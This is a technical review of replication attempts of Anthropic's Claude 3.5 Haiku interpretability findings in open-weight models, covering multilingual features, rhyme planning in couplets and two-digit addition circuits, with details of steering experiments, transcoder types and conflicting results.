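For the language result, Hanna and colleagues used the GemmaScope PLTs to trace Gemma 2 2B on the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"). They found separate groups of features for basketball and for Spanish. When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their original value at every position after the special starting token, the model's continuation changed from "baloncesto en la NBA" to "basket for the Boston Celtics". The language changed but the topic didn't, as one would expect if the model handles the two separately.

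The test is weaker than the Haiku experiment it follows because Hanna and colleagues only switched Spanish off, whereas the Haiku study replaced one language with another. If English is the model's default, it may fall back on English whenever something disturbs its Spanish. Replacing the Spanish features with French ones and getting French would rule this out. The suppressed group is also labeled "Spanish / non-English text", and suppressing features for non-English text should produce English whether or not the model represents Spanish separately. The paper shows only one sampled continuation for each condition.

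There is even less evidence for the French results. In the joint report, Lindsey and colleagues include a graph of Gemma 2 2B for 'Le contraire de "petit" est "', the French prompt for the opposite of "small". Readers can open the graph and inspect its features, but the report gives no intervention results for it. Birardi and Paulo's automatic method can't be applied directly to other languages because its rules depend on a list of English function words. The rules mislabelled features on a version of the same French prompt until Birardi and Paulo added French words to the list.

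### Multilingual models trained from scratch

The most thorough work on the language result is *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025). Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained their own models instead of using Gemma, which let them control the shares of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese in the training data. They trained four 12-layer models in the style of GPT-2, with about 178 million parameters each, and four 4-layer models on simple children's stories. In each set, the share of English ranged from 90% down to 20%, where all five languages had equal shares. A ninth model was trained without English. The researchers trained CLTs on text balanced across the languages, computed the graphs with *circuit-tracer*, and added Llama 3.2 1B for comparison.

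Their main measure is a multilingual score for each feature. Let $p_l(f)$ be the share of the text sequences that activate feature *f* which are in language *l*. The score is the entropy of these five shares,

$$H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

divided by its largest possible value, log 5, so that it runs from 0 to 1. A feature active only on Arabic text scores 0, one split evenly between English and French scores 0.43, and one equally common in all five languages scores 1. Harrasse and colleagues weight each feature by how often it is active and average the results for each layer.

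In the 12-layer models and Llama 3.2 1B, the score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. Lindsey and colleagues had found the same pattern in Haiku with a different measure, the number of features active on both a paragraph and its translation divided by the number active on either.

The Haiku measure is more convincing than the entropy score because it includes a baseline, the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. A feature for digits or punctuation would be active in all five languages and get a high entropy score even though it represents no shared meaning. The rise in the middle layers therefore only suggests shared meaning, and the graphs are stronger evidence. For prompts about the seasons or the days of the week, Harrasse and colleagues found groups of middle-layer features that serve several languages, with language-specific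 groups before and after them. Circuits for determiners, words such as "the", stayed mostly language-specific.

The model trained without English is the study's most useful addition to the Haiku result. Its scores rose and fell in the same way, peaking at layers 5 and 6, so a shared middle region doesn't require English in the training data. Studying Haiku could not have shown this, because its training mixture is fixed and unpublished. Harrasse and colleagues go beyond their evidence in calling the shared region an architectural property, since they mainly varied the training mixture and the depth, and the 4-layer models did not show the pattern.

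They agree with Anthropic that English can act as a default. In both their GPT-2-style models and Llama, the dominant language had fewer features that are active on most of its tokens, which may mean that writing in it takes less of a signal. As the share of English in the training data rose, the overlap between other languages' features and English features grew from 77% to 84%.

The two studies differ on where the output language is decided. Lindsey and colleagues changed it in Haiku through features in the first few layers. Harrasse and colleagues found such early features in some contexts, for example after an opening quotation mark, but not consistently. In their models, the output language depends mostly on a small number of late-layer features that are active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their language. The Haiku prompts all ended with an opening quotation mark, so early features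 may have mattered there partly because of the form of the prompt. The Spanish group in Gemma 2 2B looks more like what Harrasse and colleagues found, since all 13 of its features come from layer 17 or later of the model's 26 layers.

To test the late features, Harrasse and colleagues set those for one language to zero and added those for another, using activations from a translated prompt. This substantially improved the rank of the right word in the new language. But making that word the model's top prediction usually required changing other features too or searching over intervention strengths. They write in their abstract that the intervention allows one language to replace another, which is true of the successful cases, but they don't report how often it succeeded.

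They also asked why the models remained worse in other languages despite the shared features. They trained copies of a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German and looked at which features changed. The largest changes were in the last layers, where the model turns shared meaning into words of a particular language. Arabic also had a problem at the input. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, often broke Arabic words into small fragments even though its training data was balanced, and layers up to the third mainly put the words back together.

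Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller Anthropic model does, especially between languages with different alphabets, such as English and Chinese. No open study has yet tested whether this sharing increases with model size. The trained-from-scratch models are too small to test this, and Harrasse and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to models with 10 billion parameters or more.

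## Did the poem-planning result reproduce?

The poem-planning result has partly reproduced. Open-weight models that can rhyme carry the rhyme from the end of one line to the end of the next, and researchers have changed how the second line ends by altering the model's activity at the end of the first. Anthropic made a stronger claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku, that it represents a particular rhyme word at the line break and writes the next line to lead up to it. The open tests have found only fragments of that behaviour, mostly in the larger models.

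### The original finding

Anthropic's researchers gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model can improvise a sensible line and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it can plan by choosing "rabbit" first and then writing a line that leads to it.

In the Haiku study, Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the newline token between the two lines. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, as expected if the model plans its rhymes. By adding a feature for "green", they could also make the line end in that word, which does not rhyme with "grab it".

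*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes how Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the newline was special. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, intervening at one token of the prompt at a time, and measured how likely the model became to end the line differently. Only the intervention at the newline had an effect. The newline comes several tokens before the rhyme, so simply making "green" more likely as the next word would not explain the result.

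"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports steering Claude 3.5 Haiku toward a planned word in a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. But planned-word features turned up in only about half of the poems examined, so either the cross-layer transcoder missed them in the other half or Haiku doesn't always plan. The paper doesn't report the steering strength, so anyone repeating the experiment has to guess it.

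### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, split the planning claim into two conditions. **Forward planning** means that an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to write that word or concept later than the next token. **Backward planning** means the same representation also causes the model to write a context in which the word or concept fits.

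They illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would count as backward planning only if the representation also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because the model can predict "is" without knowing the capital.

Both conditions are causal, and an experiment by Hanna and Ameisen illustrates why that matters. Other researchers had taken it as evidence of planning when a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could predict what the model would write later. Hanna and Ameisen trained probes to predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a children's story. The probes did well on Llama 3 8B, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1. The researchers then replaced the model's activity at the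 last token of the prompt, in every layer, with its activity from a prompt that had led to another animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases. A probe can therefore find information that the model hardly uses.

Two other groups use similar definitions with different thresholds. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, count backward planning as successful if the words in the middle of the line make the intended rhyme more likely. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, require a feature at an earlier position that promotes the later word. Suppressing the feature must change the next token and at least one token in between, and must remove the later word from the output. If the feature affects the word only when they steer it immediately before the word, they call it improvisation.

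### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen began with a task that needs little foresight. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". They had Claude write such descriptions of jobs and objects, then filtered them by hand and rewrote some. Of the final 458, 105 call for "an". They tested five Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. When "a" was correct, all five wrote it more than 80% of the time. The two smallest always wrote "a", even when "an" was correct. Accuracy on "an" rose with size and passed 80% only in the 14B model.

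They then computed attribution graphs with *circuit-tracer* and the public PLTs for Qwen3. In the 14B model's graph for the accountant sentence, features for accounting activate features that promote the word "accountant", which activate features that promote "an". Even the models that did badly on the task had features for the planned word.

To test these features, the researchers set them to zero in the examples where a model had been right, and the probability of "an" fell. Where a model had been wrong, they multiplied the features by 5, and its performance on "an" improved greatly. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", which fits the idea that "a" is the default and needs no planning. Multiplying randomly chosen features by 5 did not improve performance, although setting them to zero occasionally hurt it.

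One objection is that the "accountant" feature might just have an output direction close to that of the token "an". To check, Hanna and Ameisen let the planning features act only directly on the output and held all other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence passes through other features, as in the graph.

Another objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit. Prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" are harder to explain that way, because the model has to choose "is" to agree with a number it hasn't written yet. Models below 8B mostly failed and wrote things like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb. The 8B and 14B models always got "is" right.

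The effect did not extend to every language. When the model had to choose between "el" and "la" for a Spanish noun, few planning features were active and steering them did little. Results were better in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". With ten test sentences, swapping one sentence's planning features for another's produced the expected measure word in 20% of cases for the smallest model, and the rate generally rose with model size, to 52.2%.

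Maar and colleagues found an effect on articles in all 23 models they tested, including ones as small as 1B. When they altered a model's activity at the end of a question to move the answer from "an eye" to "a heart", for example, the article changed as well as the noun. Their questions were easier, since they kept only those that at least two of three 4B to 8B models answered correctly, and their prompts included worked examples with both articles. A small model may therefore be able to plan for an article when the prompt makes the task very clear. The planned word is only one token after the article, though, whereas the rhyme in the carrot couplet comes several words later.

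### Couplets in Qwen3

For a test closer to the original, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3 32B write 985 new first lines of couplets on 43 topics, so that the smaller models were unlikely to complete them from memory. Each model then wrote a second line, and the researchers used a pronouncing dictionary to check whether the final vowels and consonants matched. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or about 80% if only the vowels had to match, as in "craze" and "page". After "Whispers of dread in the quietest breath", it wrote "A shadow that creeps through the darkness of death".

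They traced up to 100 successful rhymes per model back from the rhyming word. In the larger models, the graphs show a process that starts late:

1. The model begins the second line with little sign of a plan.
2. As the line nears its end, features that detect this become active.
3. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, where "end of line" features are active.
4. Attention copies the rhyme features from there into the second line, where they stay active until the model writes a rhyming word.

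Hanna and Ameisen confirmed several steps by steering. They used only couplets that the model had rhymed correctly, so the starting accuracy was 100%. Setting the "end of line" features at the end of the first line to −5 times their normal value reduced accuracy to below 20% in every model except the smallest. Suppressing the "near end of line" features had a similar effect, and amplifying them made most models rhyme more than two tokens too early. The graph does not explain where attention goes, so they tested that step separately by redirecting the five attention heads that the "near end of line" features influenced most. Accuracy fell again, though by less.

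Qwen3 usually represents a rhyme such as "-ayed" with two features, one for the vowel and one for the final "d". The tokens that activate these features most are often word fragments that spell the same sound in different ways. The features may be the model's own rough rules, or the transcoders may have split a single rule into pieces. The same uncertainty applies to the letter-ending features for "bent" in the joint report.

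Rhyme features were hard to find automatically. Hanna and Ameisen looked for features whose ten most activating tokens were short and varied, with at least seven beginning with the same vowel or ending with the same consonant. This rule rarely selected the wrong features but missed quite a few rhyme features, so the steering results probably understate how much control rhyme features have.

**Steering to a new rhyme.** At the end of the first line, they multiplied the original rhyme features by −3 and added the rhyme features of a randomly chosen couplet at 7 times their normal value, settings they found by manual search. The 14B model then wrote a line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if only the vowels had to match. It normally rhymed about 60% of the time. By their definition, this is forward planning because activity at the end of line one determines a sound at the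 end of line two.

To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under steering, then had the model finish each one while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the steered line to prepare for the new rhyme, it should have finished that line with the new rhyme more often, but it did so about equally often for both lines. When they stopped steering, the model finished the steered line with the *original* rhyme almost 60% of the time.

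Steering did change the middle of the line. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered line diverged from the original earlier than random sampling alone would explain. But the new words did not lead up to the new rhyme much better than the old ones did. The results for the two largest models moved slightly in the expected direction, which Hanna and Ameisen interpreted as a possible beginning of backward planning.

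**Local planning.** A few of the 14B model's graphs contained features for a specific upcoming word, such as "say *night*", which was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen steered models with such features on neutral sentences from children's stories. Sometimes the model wrote a whole phrase that led up to the word, such as "had a recurring dream". Even in the 14B model, though, only about 10% of outputs contained the word, were coherent and had adapted the preceding words to it. The "say *night*" feature resembles the "rabbit" feature in Haiku, but the model appears to use it to plan a short phrase, and such features occurred in only a small minority of couplets.

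Ameisen was a lead author of Anthropic's original work, so the mostly negative result on couplets is unlikely to come from a misunderstanding of the method.

### The carrot couplet on Gemma 2 2B

Nainani and colleagues gave the original prompt to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which produced the line "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. For each word of the line, they selected the features that accounted for at least 60% of the model's prediction and kept those that promoted a later word. They then suppressed these features in groups to see whether the rest of the line changed.

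The researchers found no group of features that met both of their criteria for planning at the tokens from "A" to "tasty". Inspecting the features behind "habit" by hand, they found some for sound fragments such as "et" and others for compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". Features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last step. Their working explanation is that the model improvised, choosing "habit" because it had the right sound and suited a line about having to do something.

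The same procedure found planning in code, so it can detect planning. In one of the 60 programming problems analysed, Gemma had to sort a list of pairs by the second element. When it wrote the comma after the list's name, a feature for the "1" it would need several tokens later was already active. With that feature suppressed, Gemma closed the bracket instead and never wrote the "1". On other problems, and sometimes on successive tokens of the same problem, it improvised.

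The negative result on poetry comes from one couplet, and the criteria test for a word rather than a sound. If Gemma carried only a rhyme sound forward, as Qwen3 does, a feature for that sound might not promote "habit" strongly enough to pass the first filter.

### Steering at the line break

In April 2026, Jacopin reported in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that the steering-location experiment had replicated on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with the public CLTs. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the final word. For a poem whose third line ended in "about", Jacopin suppressed the features for "-out" words and added a feature for "around", applying this intervention at each token of the prompt in turn. The probability of "around" stayed at about 0.00000005 when the intervention was at any token except the last, where it rose to 0.457.

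The shape of the result matched Anthropic's, but the position did not. Haiku responded to interventions at the newline, before it had written any of the second line. In Jacopin's prompts, the effective position was the final token, just before the word the model was about to write. An intervention there can change the next word even if the model has no plan. A correction in July 2026 acknowledged this and reported that intervening at the newline had no effect in either model.

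The September paper, *Planning or Improvisation?*, examines the discrepancy by separating three questions that the original experiment combined: whether steering works at only one position, whether that position is the newline, and whether features for the coming rhyme are active there. Jacopin tested seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme, using Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two small Qwen3 models, at eight steering strengths.

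In each of the seven models, steering had an effect at only one position. That position was the final token of the prompt in six models and the second-to-last token in the other. But the effect was large enough to change the text only in Gemma and Llama, where the probability of the injected word was 0.48 and 0.85, respectively. In the Qwen3 models, the probability never rose above 0.009.

As a control, Jacopin injected random features, and most of them also had their largest effect at the final token, though it was much smaller. So the final token is where added features have the most effect, and finding a single effective position is not evidence of a plan. In a second control, Jacopin scrambled Gemma's trained weights and the effect disappeared, so the procedure doesn't produce it in every network.

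Steering at the newline had no effect on the injected word at any strength. Jacopin also counted the active features that promoted words with the upcoming rhyme. These features were rarer at the newline than in the middle of a line on Gemma and Llama, and about equally common in both places on Qwen3.

A prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the poems off at the newline after line three, steered the models there, and let them write all of line four. The table shows how many lines began with the injected word and how many ended in its rhyme.

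| Model and CLT | Lines per condition | Began with the injected word, unsteered → steered | Ended in the injected rhyme, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 features | 720 | 0 → 703 | 21 → 38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 million features | 720 | 0 → 366 | 0 → 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 524,000 features | 540 | 1 → 470 | 0 → 4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 16,000 features per layer | 180 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 2 |

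In Gemma and Llama, steering at the newline usually controlled the next word and then lost its influence. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about." The rise from 21 to 38 is misleading because many of those lines repeated the injected word. Among lines where that word did not appear before the end, the count fell from 20 to 4. Jacopin made this recount after seeing the results, but the original count doesn't show a clear effect either. Even in the least sensitive case, the experiment was large enough to detect a change of about 6 percentage points, far below the 70% reported for Haiku.

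Jacopin's last test used no features, so unlike the earlier tests it didn't depend on having the right ones. It took pairs of poems that were identical except for the rhyme at the end of the third line, and replaced Gemma's internal activity at the newline after that line, in every layer, with the activity from the other poem. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The activity at the two newlines did differ, so it contains information about how the line ended, but Gemma doesn't use that information to choose the rhyme.

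This is strong evidence that Gemma 2 2B does not store the plan at the newline, and missing features cannot explain the result. It is weaker evidence that the model has no plan at all, because the last word of line three was still in place and attention could read the rhyme from there, as it does in Qwen3.

Jacopin's sweeps did cover that last word and found no effect there either. But they used features that promote particular words, such as "around". These features probably work best right before the output, while the attention heads that fetch a rhyme may read something else. Anthropic found its features by working back through a graph from a finished rhyme. Jacopin did not do this, saying that no suitable tool for these CLTs runs on consumer hardware. But Neuronpedia's explorer offers CLT graphs for Gemma 2 2B, so someone could check whether they contain a "rabbit" feature at the newline.

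Jacopin has no apparent link to Anthropic and published the code and data. Hanna and Ameisen used PLTs and found little backward planning in couplets, but both papers describe them as having reproduced rhyme planning with CLTs.

### Steering without transcoders

The best evidence in favour of planning comes from Maar and colleagues, who avoided transcoders altogether. They tested 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, from 1B to 32B. For each of ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ake", they had Claude write 105 first lines. They recorded a model's average activity at the end of the 85 lines they set aside for this purpose. To move a model from one rhyme family to another, they added the difference between the two averages at a single token:

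$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{2} - \bar{x}_{1})$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ is the average for the original rhyme family and $\bar{x}_2$ is the average for the new one. The experiment used the layer and position that worked best for each model, with 1,000 couplets generated per pair of rhymes.

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, and nearly all of them produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. Steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in both their base and chat versions.

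To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word. If the model had chosen the words "And stood for years, enduring every" to lead up to "trick", it should write a word that rhymes with "trick" more often than chance, even without the first line. All the models did. Lines steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as normal lines led to the original one.

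This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen's result, although both studies include Qwen3 models. Two differences between the tests may explain this. Maar and colleagues test whether the middle of the line makes the rhyme more likely than chance, while Hanna and Ameisen test whether a steered line suits the new rhyme better than the original line does. Hanna and Ameisen also keep the first line in the model's context. The model can get the rhyme from that line whatever the second line says, so a small contribution from the second line would be hard to detect. Models may therefore do some backward planning that is too weak to pass Hanna and Ameisen's stricter test.

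The most detailed evidence of how such a plan might work comes from Gemma 2 9B. Two attention heads attend to the last word of the first line and the newline, and contribute to the output mainly towards the end of the second line. In four couplets, Maar and colleagues copied only these two heads' activity from a steered run into a normal one and recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect.

They also found a sparse autoencoder feature that is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the newline after the first line of a couplet, but not on the newline after the second line, where no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the same words but not on the newline, which matches the failure of newline steering in that model.

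Even in the largest models, steering toward a particular word worked less well than in Haiku. When Maar and colleagues tried to make a line end in "night" rather than "light", or the reverse, steering changed the word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Comparisons between models are rough, because the same steering multiplier can disturb one model much more than another. Jacopin's steering vector for rhymes had a length of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B.

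### Why the results differ from Haiku's

Much of the disagreement among the open studies comes from where researchers steer the model. Steering at the last word of line one works in every model that Maar and colleagues tested, but it is the least convincing evidence of a plan, because it may just change the rhyme sound that later layers receive. If "brick" becomes more like "pain", even a model that chooses its rhyme only at the end of the next line will rhyme with "pain". The effect was usually strongest in the lower layers, which process the word itself, and this makes the simpler explanation more likely.

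A newline has no sound, so steering at one is a better test of planning. The "rabbit" feature in Haiku is even better evidence, because "rabbit" doesn't appear in the first line and the model must have selected it from the words that rhyme with "grab it".

Whether the result reproduced depends on the definition of planning. If planning only requires that activity at the end of line one control the rhyme of line two, the result has reproduced in Qwen3 8B and 14B and in the models Maar and colleagues tested. If the middle of the line must also make the rhyme more likely, the evidence is mixed. If the model must choose a specific word at the line break and build the whole line around it, none of these studies has reproduced the result. The closest results are the short phrases of Qwen3 14B and the partial control over "night" and "light" in Gemma 3 27B.

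**The width of the transcoders** probably affects how a rhyme looks in a graph. With the 426,000-feature CLT for Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin found features that grouped into 35 rhyme endings. With the 2.5-million-feature CLT, individual words had their own features. A narrow dictionary could therefore hide a "rabbit" feature inside a broader one for the rhyme. Transcoder quality also had a large effect on steering. Across the CLTs Jacopin tested, the best result ranged from a fourfold to a ten-million-fold increase in the probability of the injected word. But a narrow dictionary can't explain the result of replacing Gemma's newline activity, since that test used no dictionary. It also can't explain why Maar and colleagues found strong newline effects in only two model families, since their main tests didn't use one either.

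**Model size** fits more of the evidence than the other explanations. Larger Qwen3 models were better at planning for articles and at rhyming, and steering them towards a new rhyme worked better. Control over single words was also greater in Gemma 3 27B than in Gemma 2 9B. Haiku is probably larger than most of these models. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning develops late because a model has to learn a different way to prepare for each kind of word, and it can improve its predictions in easier ways first.

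The model family, and presumably its training, matters as well as size. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the newline had little effect in Qwen3 models of up to 32B, yet it worked in Gemma 2 9B.

Gemma 3 27B is the best candidate for a closer replication because it responds to steering at the newline and Google DeepMind has released PLTs for it. Tracing a couplet in this model would show whether a feature for the second line's final word is active at the newline. Suppressing that feature would then show whether the rest of the line changes too, as it did when Haiku's "starving rabbit" became "a powerful habit".

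## Did the arithmetic results reproduce?

Researchers have found parts of the arithmetic result in open-weight models, but nobody appears to have published a replication of the original test, which traced a two-digit sum through a whole model and then steered the features. The closest open work is a study of number comparison in GPT-2 and a set of experiments on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama experiments are also relevant to a dispute about how language models add. Some researchers who analysed open models without transcoders describe a different method from the one in Anthropic's graphs.

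### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced how it reached the answer, 95. They found that the model works out the approximate size of the sum and its last digit in parallel, instead of adding column by column and carrying the 1, as people learn to do at school.

On the approximate side, features for "add something near 57" activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates "the sum is near 92". On the exact side, features for a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", which activates "the sum ends in 5". The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

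The features in the middle of each path are lookup-table features, since each works like one entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why a model would need them. Before the cut-off, a feature's input is a weighted sum, so the contributions of the left and right numbers simply add up. If *f* is that input, then

$$f(1{+}4) + f(2{+}3) = f(1{+}3) + f(2{+}4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be positive for both 1+4 and 2+3. It would then also be positive for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4. So no feature can detect the sum of two numbers in a single step, and the model needs intermediate features for particular combinations.

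Ameisen and colleagues checked these labels by plotting each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Steering also supported the division into paths. Suppressing the last-digit features of the inputs left the approximate path mostly intact, and suppressing the approximate features did not affect the last-digit path. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

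Lindsey and colleagues found that the same "6 and 9" feature was also active in text with no written sum, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* where the model had to predict the year, 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. They also asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, and it described carrying the 1, which did not match the method it had used. The open studies of arithmetic have not tested for this mismatch.

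### Goodfire's test on "greater than"

Goodfire tested the method on the number-comparison mechanism in GPT-2 Small. The model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with two digits, and a sensible answer is greater than 11. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had identified a group of MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

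Goodfire trained the CLT on 100 million tokens, with 49,152 features for each of the 12 layers (589,824 in all). On average, 79 features were active per token. When the CLT replaced the MLPs, the resulting model's most likely next token matched GPT-2's 59% of the time, which Goodfire describes as consistent with Anthropic's results.

Goodfire chose the features using one prompt and interpreted them using about a hundred prompts. It computed the graph for the 1711 prompt and, for each of the ten most likely outputs, took the 16 features with the strongest direct edges. This gave at most 160 features, fewer after removing duplicates. The researchers then hand-picked those with "particularly clear or interesting interpretations". The write-up describes nine, so readers can't tell how many of the rest made sense.

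To see what each feature does, they ran the prompt with every starting year *Y* from 1700 to 1799 and drew a heatmap with a row for each starting year and a column for each possible answer *Z*. The value in each cell is

$$H(Y, Z) = a(Y)\,\Big\langle \sum_{i \ge \ell} d^{\,i},\; u_Z \Big\rangle$$

where $a(Y)$ is the feature's activation on the prompt with year *Y*, $d^{\,i}$ is its output direction at layer *i*, ℓ is the layer at which it reads, and $u_Z$ is the vector that converts the residual stream into the logit for *Z*. A positive value means that the feature promotes *Z* directly.

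Only a feature's activation depends on the starting year, so every row of its heatmap is the same pattern multiplied by a different number. A single feature can't compute "greater than *Y*" for every *Y*, because it can only push towards a fixed set of answers, with a strength that depends on the starting year. The same is true of GPT-2's neurons, each of which has one fixed output direction, so the mechanism has to come from many units together.

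| Feature | Starting years for which it is active | Answers it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Largely independent of the year | Above 12, and most strongly above 60 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30; suppresses larger ones |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Small numbers, the opposite of what the task needs |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even numbers |
| 475549 | Mainly years ending in 1 | Numbers ending in 2 |

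Feature 425104 was the strongest input to the answer "18". It promotes 62 even when the starting year is 90, so it works as a rule of thumb that is right more often than chance. But in ordinary text, it is most active just before the later years in passages full of dates, including one date in Roman numerals. This looks much more like real comparison than the heatmap does, and Goodfire has no firm explanation for the discrepancy.

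The parity detector, feature 399423, is more surprising still, since whether a year is odd or even has nothing to do with whether it comes after another year. In ordinary text it activates most strongly on words such as "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites, including odd and even. It could also be a polysemantic feature with two unrelated uses. Suppressing it and checking whether GPT-2 still completes both kinds of text would help distinguish these explanations, but Goodfire reports no steering experiments for any of these features, so their role in GPT-2 itself is untested.

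Compared with the neurons from 2023, the features are less tidy. Some of the most influential ones depend less on the starting year than the neurons do, while others are active for so few years that they look like memorised special cases. There are several likely reasons:

- **Selection.** Hanna, Liu and Variengien combined statistics from many prompts. Goodfire's choice depended on the year 1711, so it favoured features that happen to be active at 11. Goodfire suspects that other starting years have their own narrow features.
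- **Sparsity.** Sparse training favours features that each cover a small range of inputs. In the joint report, Lindsey and colleagues consider this the likely cause of the narrow features.
- **Measurement.** The heatmap method was designed for units that write once. A CLT feature writes at several layers, and the heatmap ignores whatever it does through other features.

Repeating the selection for all hundred starting years would test the first explanation, and Goodfire suggests combining prompts in this way. If the narrow features together covered the whole century, they would form a "greater than" mechanism much like the one from 2023. The study shows that a CLT finds relevant features with little effort, but someone who didn't already know the mechanism would have had trouble working it out from those features.

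### A helix instead of a table

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models without transcoders: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the models' internal vectors for the numbers 0 to 99 lie close to a helix, a curve that goes round in circles while also moving steadily in one direction. Their formula describes a number *a* with nine values: *a* itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of four periods *T*,

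$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad (T = 2, 5, 10, 100)$$

Each period is like a clock face. On the face with period 10, each step of 1 is a turn of 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of 5, so the last digit of the sum is 5. On the face with period 100, each step is 3.6 degrees, and the angles 129.6 and 212.4 add up to 342, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are very close together on that face, so an imprecise reading could easily be off by one or two, which the short periods correct.

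To test whether the models use this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in the prompt, then replaced the model's activity on that number's token with the helix formula's value for the original number. In GPT-J this raised the logit of the original answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they restored the original activity and 3.09 when they used a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. At the final token, the activity fitted the helix for the sum, which is the main evidence that the models combine the two inputs by rotation. GPT-J is the only model in which they identified the attention heads and MLPs that do this. The helix described the activity less completely on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, where a standard method for compressing the activity into the same number of dimensions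 did better.

Both the helix account and Anthropic's graphs have a part that tracks approximate size and a part that tracks the last digit exactly. They differ on how the model adds two numbers. In Anthropic's graphs it uses a lookup table of memorised cases, whereas in the helix account it uses a rotation, which is one rule that works for any pair.

Transcoders can't be the only source of this disagreement. In 2024, before attribution graphs existed, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied the neurons of the same three models and concluded that the models add with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each respond to a range or pattern of numbers. Ameisen and colleagues say their own findings broadly agree. Researchers who looked at individual units found heuristics, with or without transcoders, while those who looked at how all the numbers are arranged together found geometric structure.

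### How sparse training can break up a circle

Transcoders may make the problem worse, though. Lindsey and colleagues write in the joint report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures because training rewards them for preserving information but not shape.

Suppose a model represents the last digit of a number as one of ten points on a circle. Describing a point by its horizontal and vertical position usually takes two active features. A sparse dictionary can instead have ten features, one per digit, each with an output direction that points to that digit's place on the circle. It then reproduces every point exactly with a single active feature, so training favours this solution. But an analyst who reads the ten labels sees ten separate facts. The angles between the output directions still record that 3 lies between 2 and 4, but an attribution graph doesn't display them. For sums,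 the dictionary can similarly have one feature for each pair of last digits. These features give the right output for every prompt, but they hide the fact that adding a digit rotates the point around the circle. A graph also covers only one prompt, so an analyst can't use it to see a pattern that exists only across many sums.

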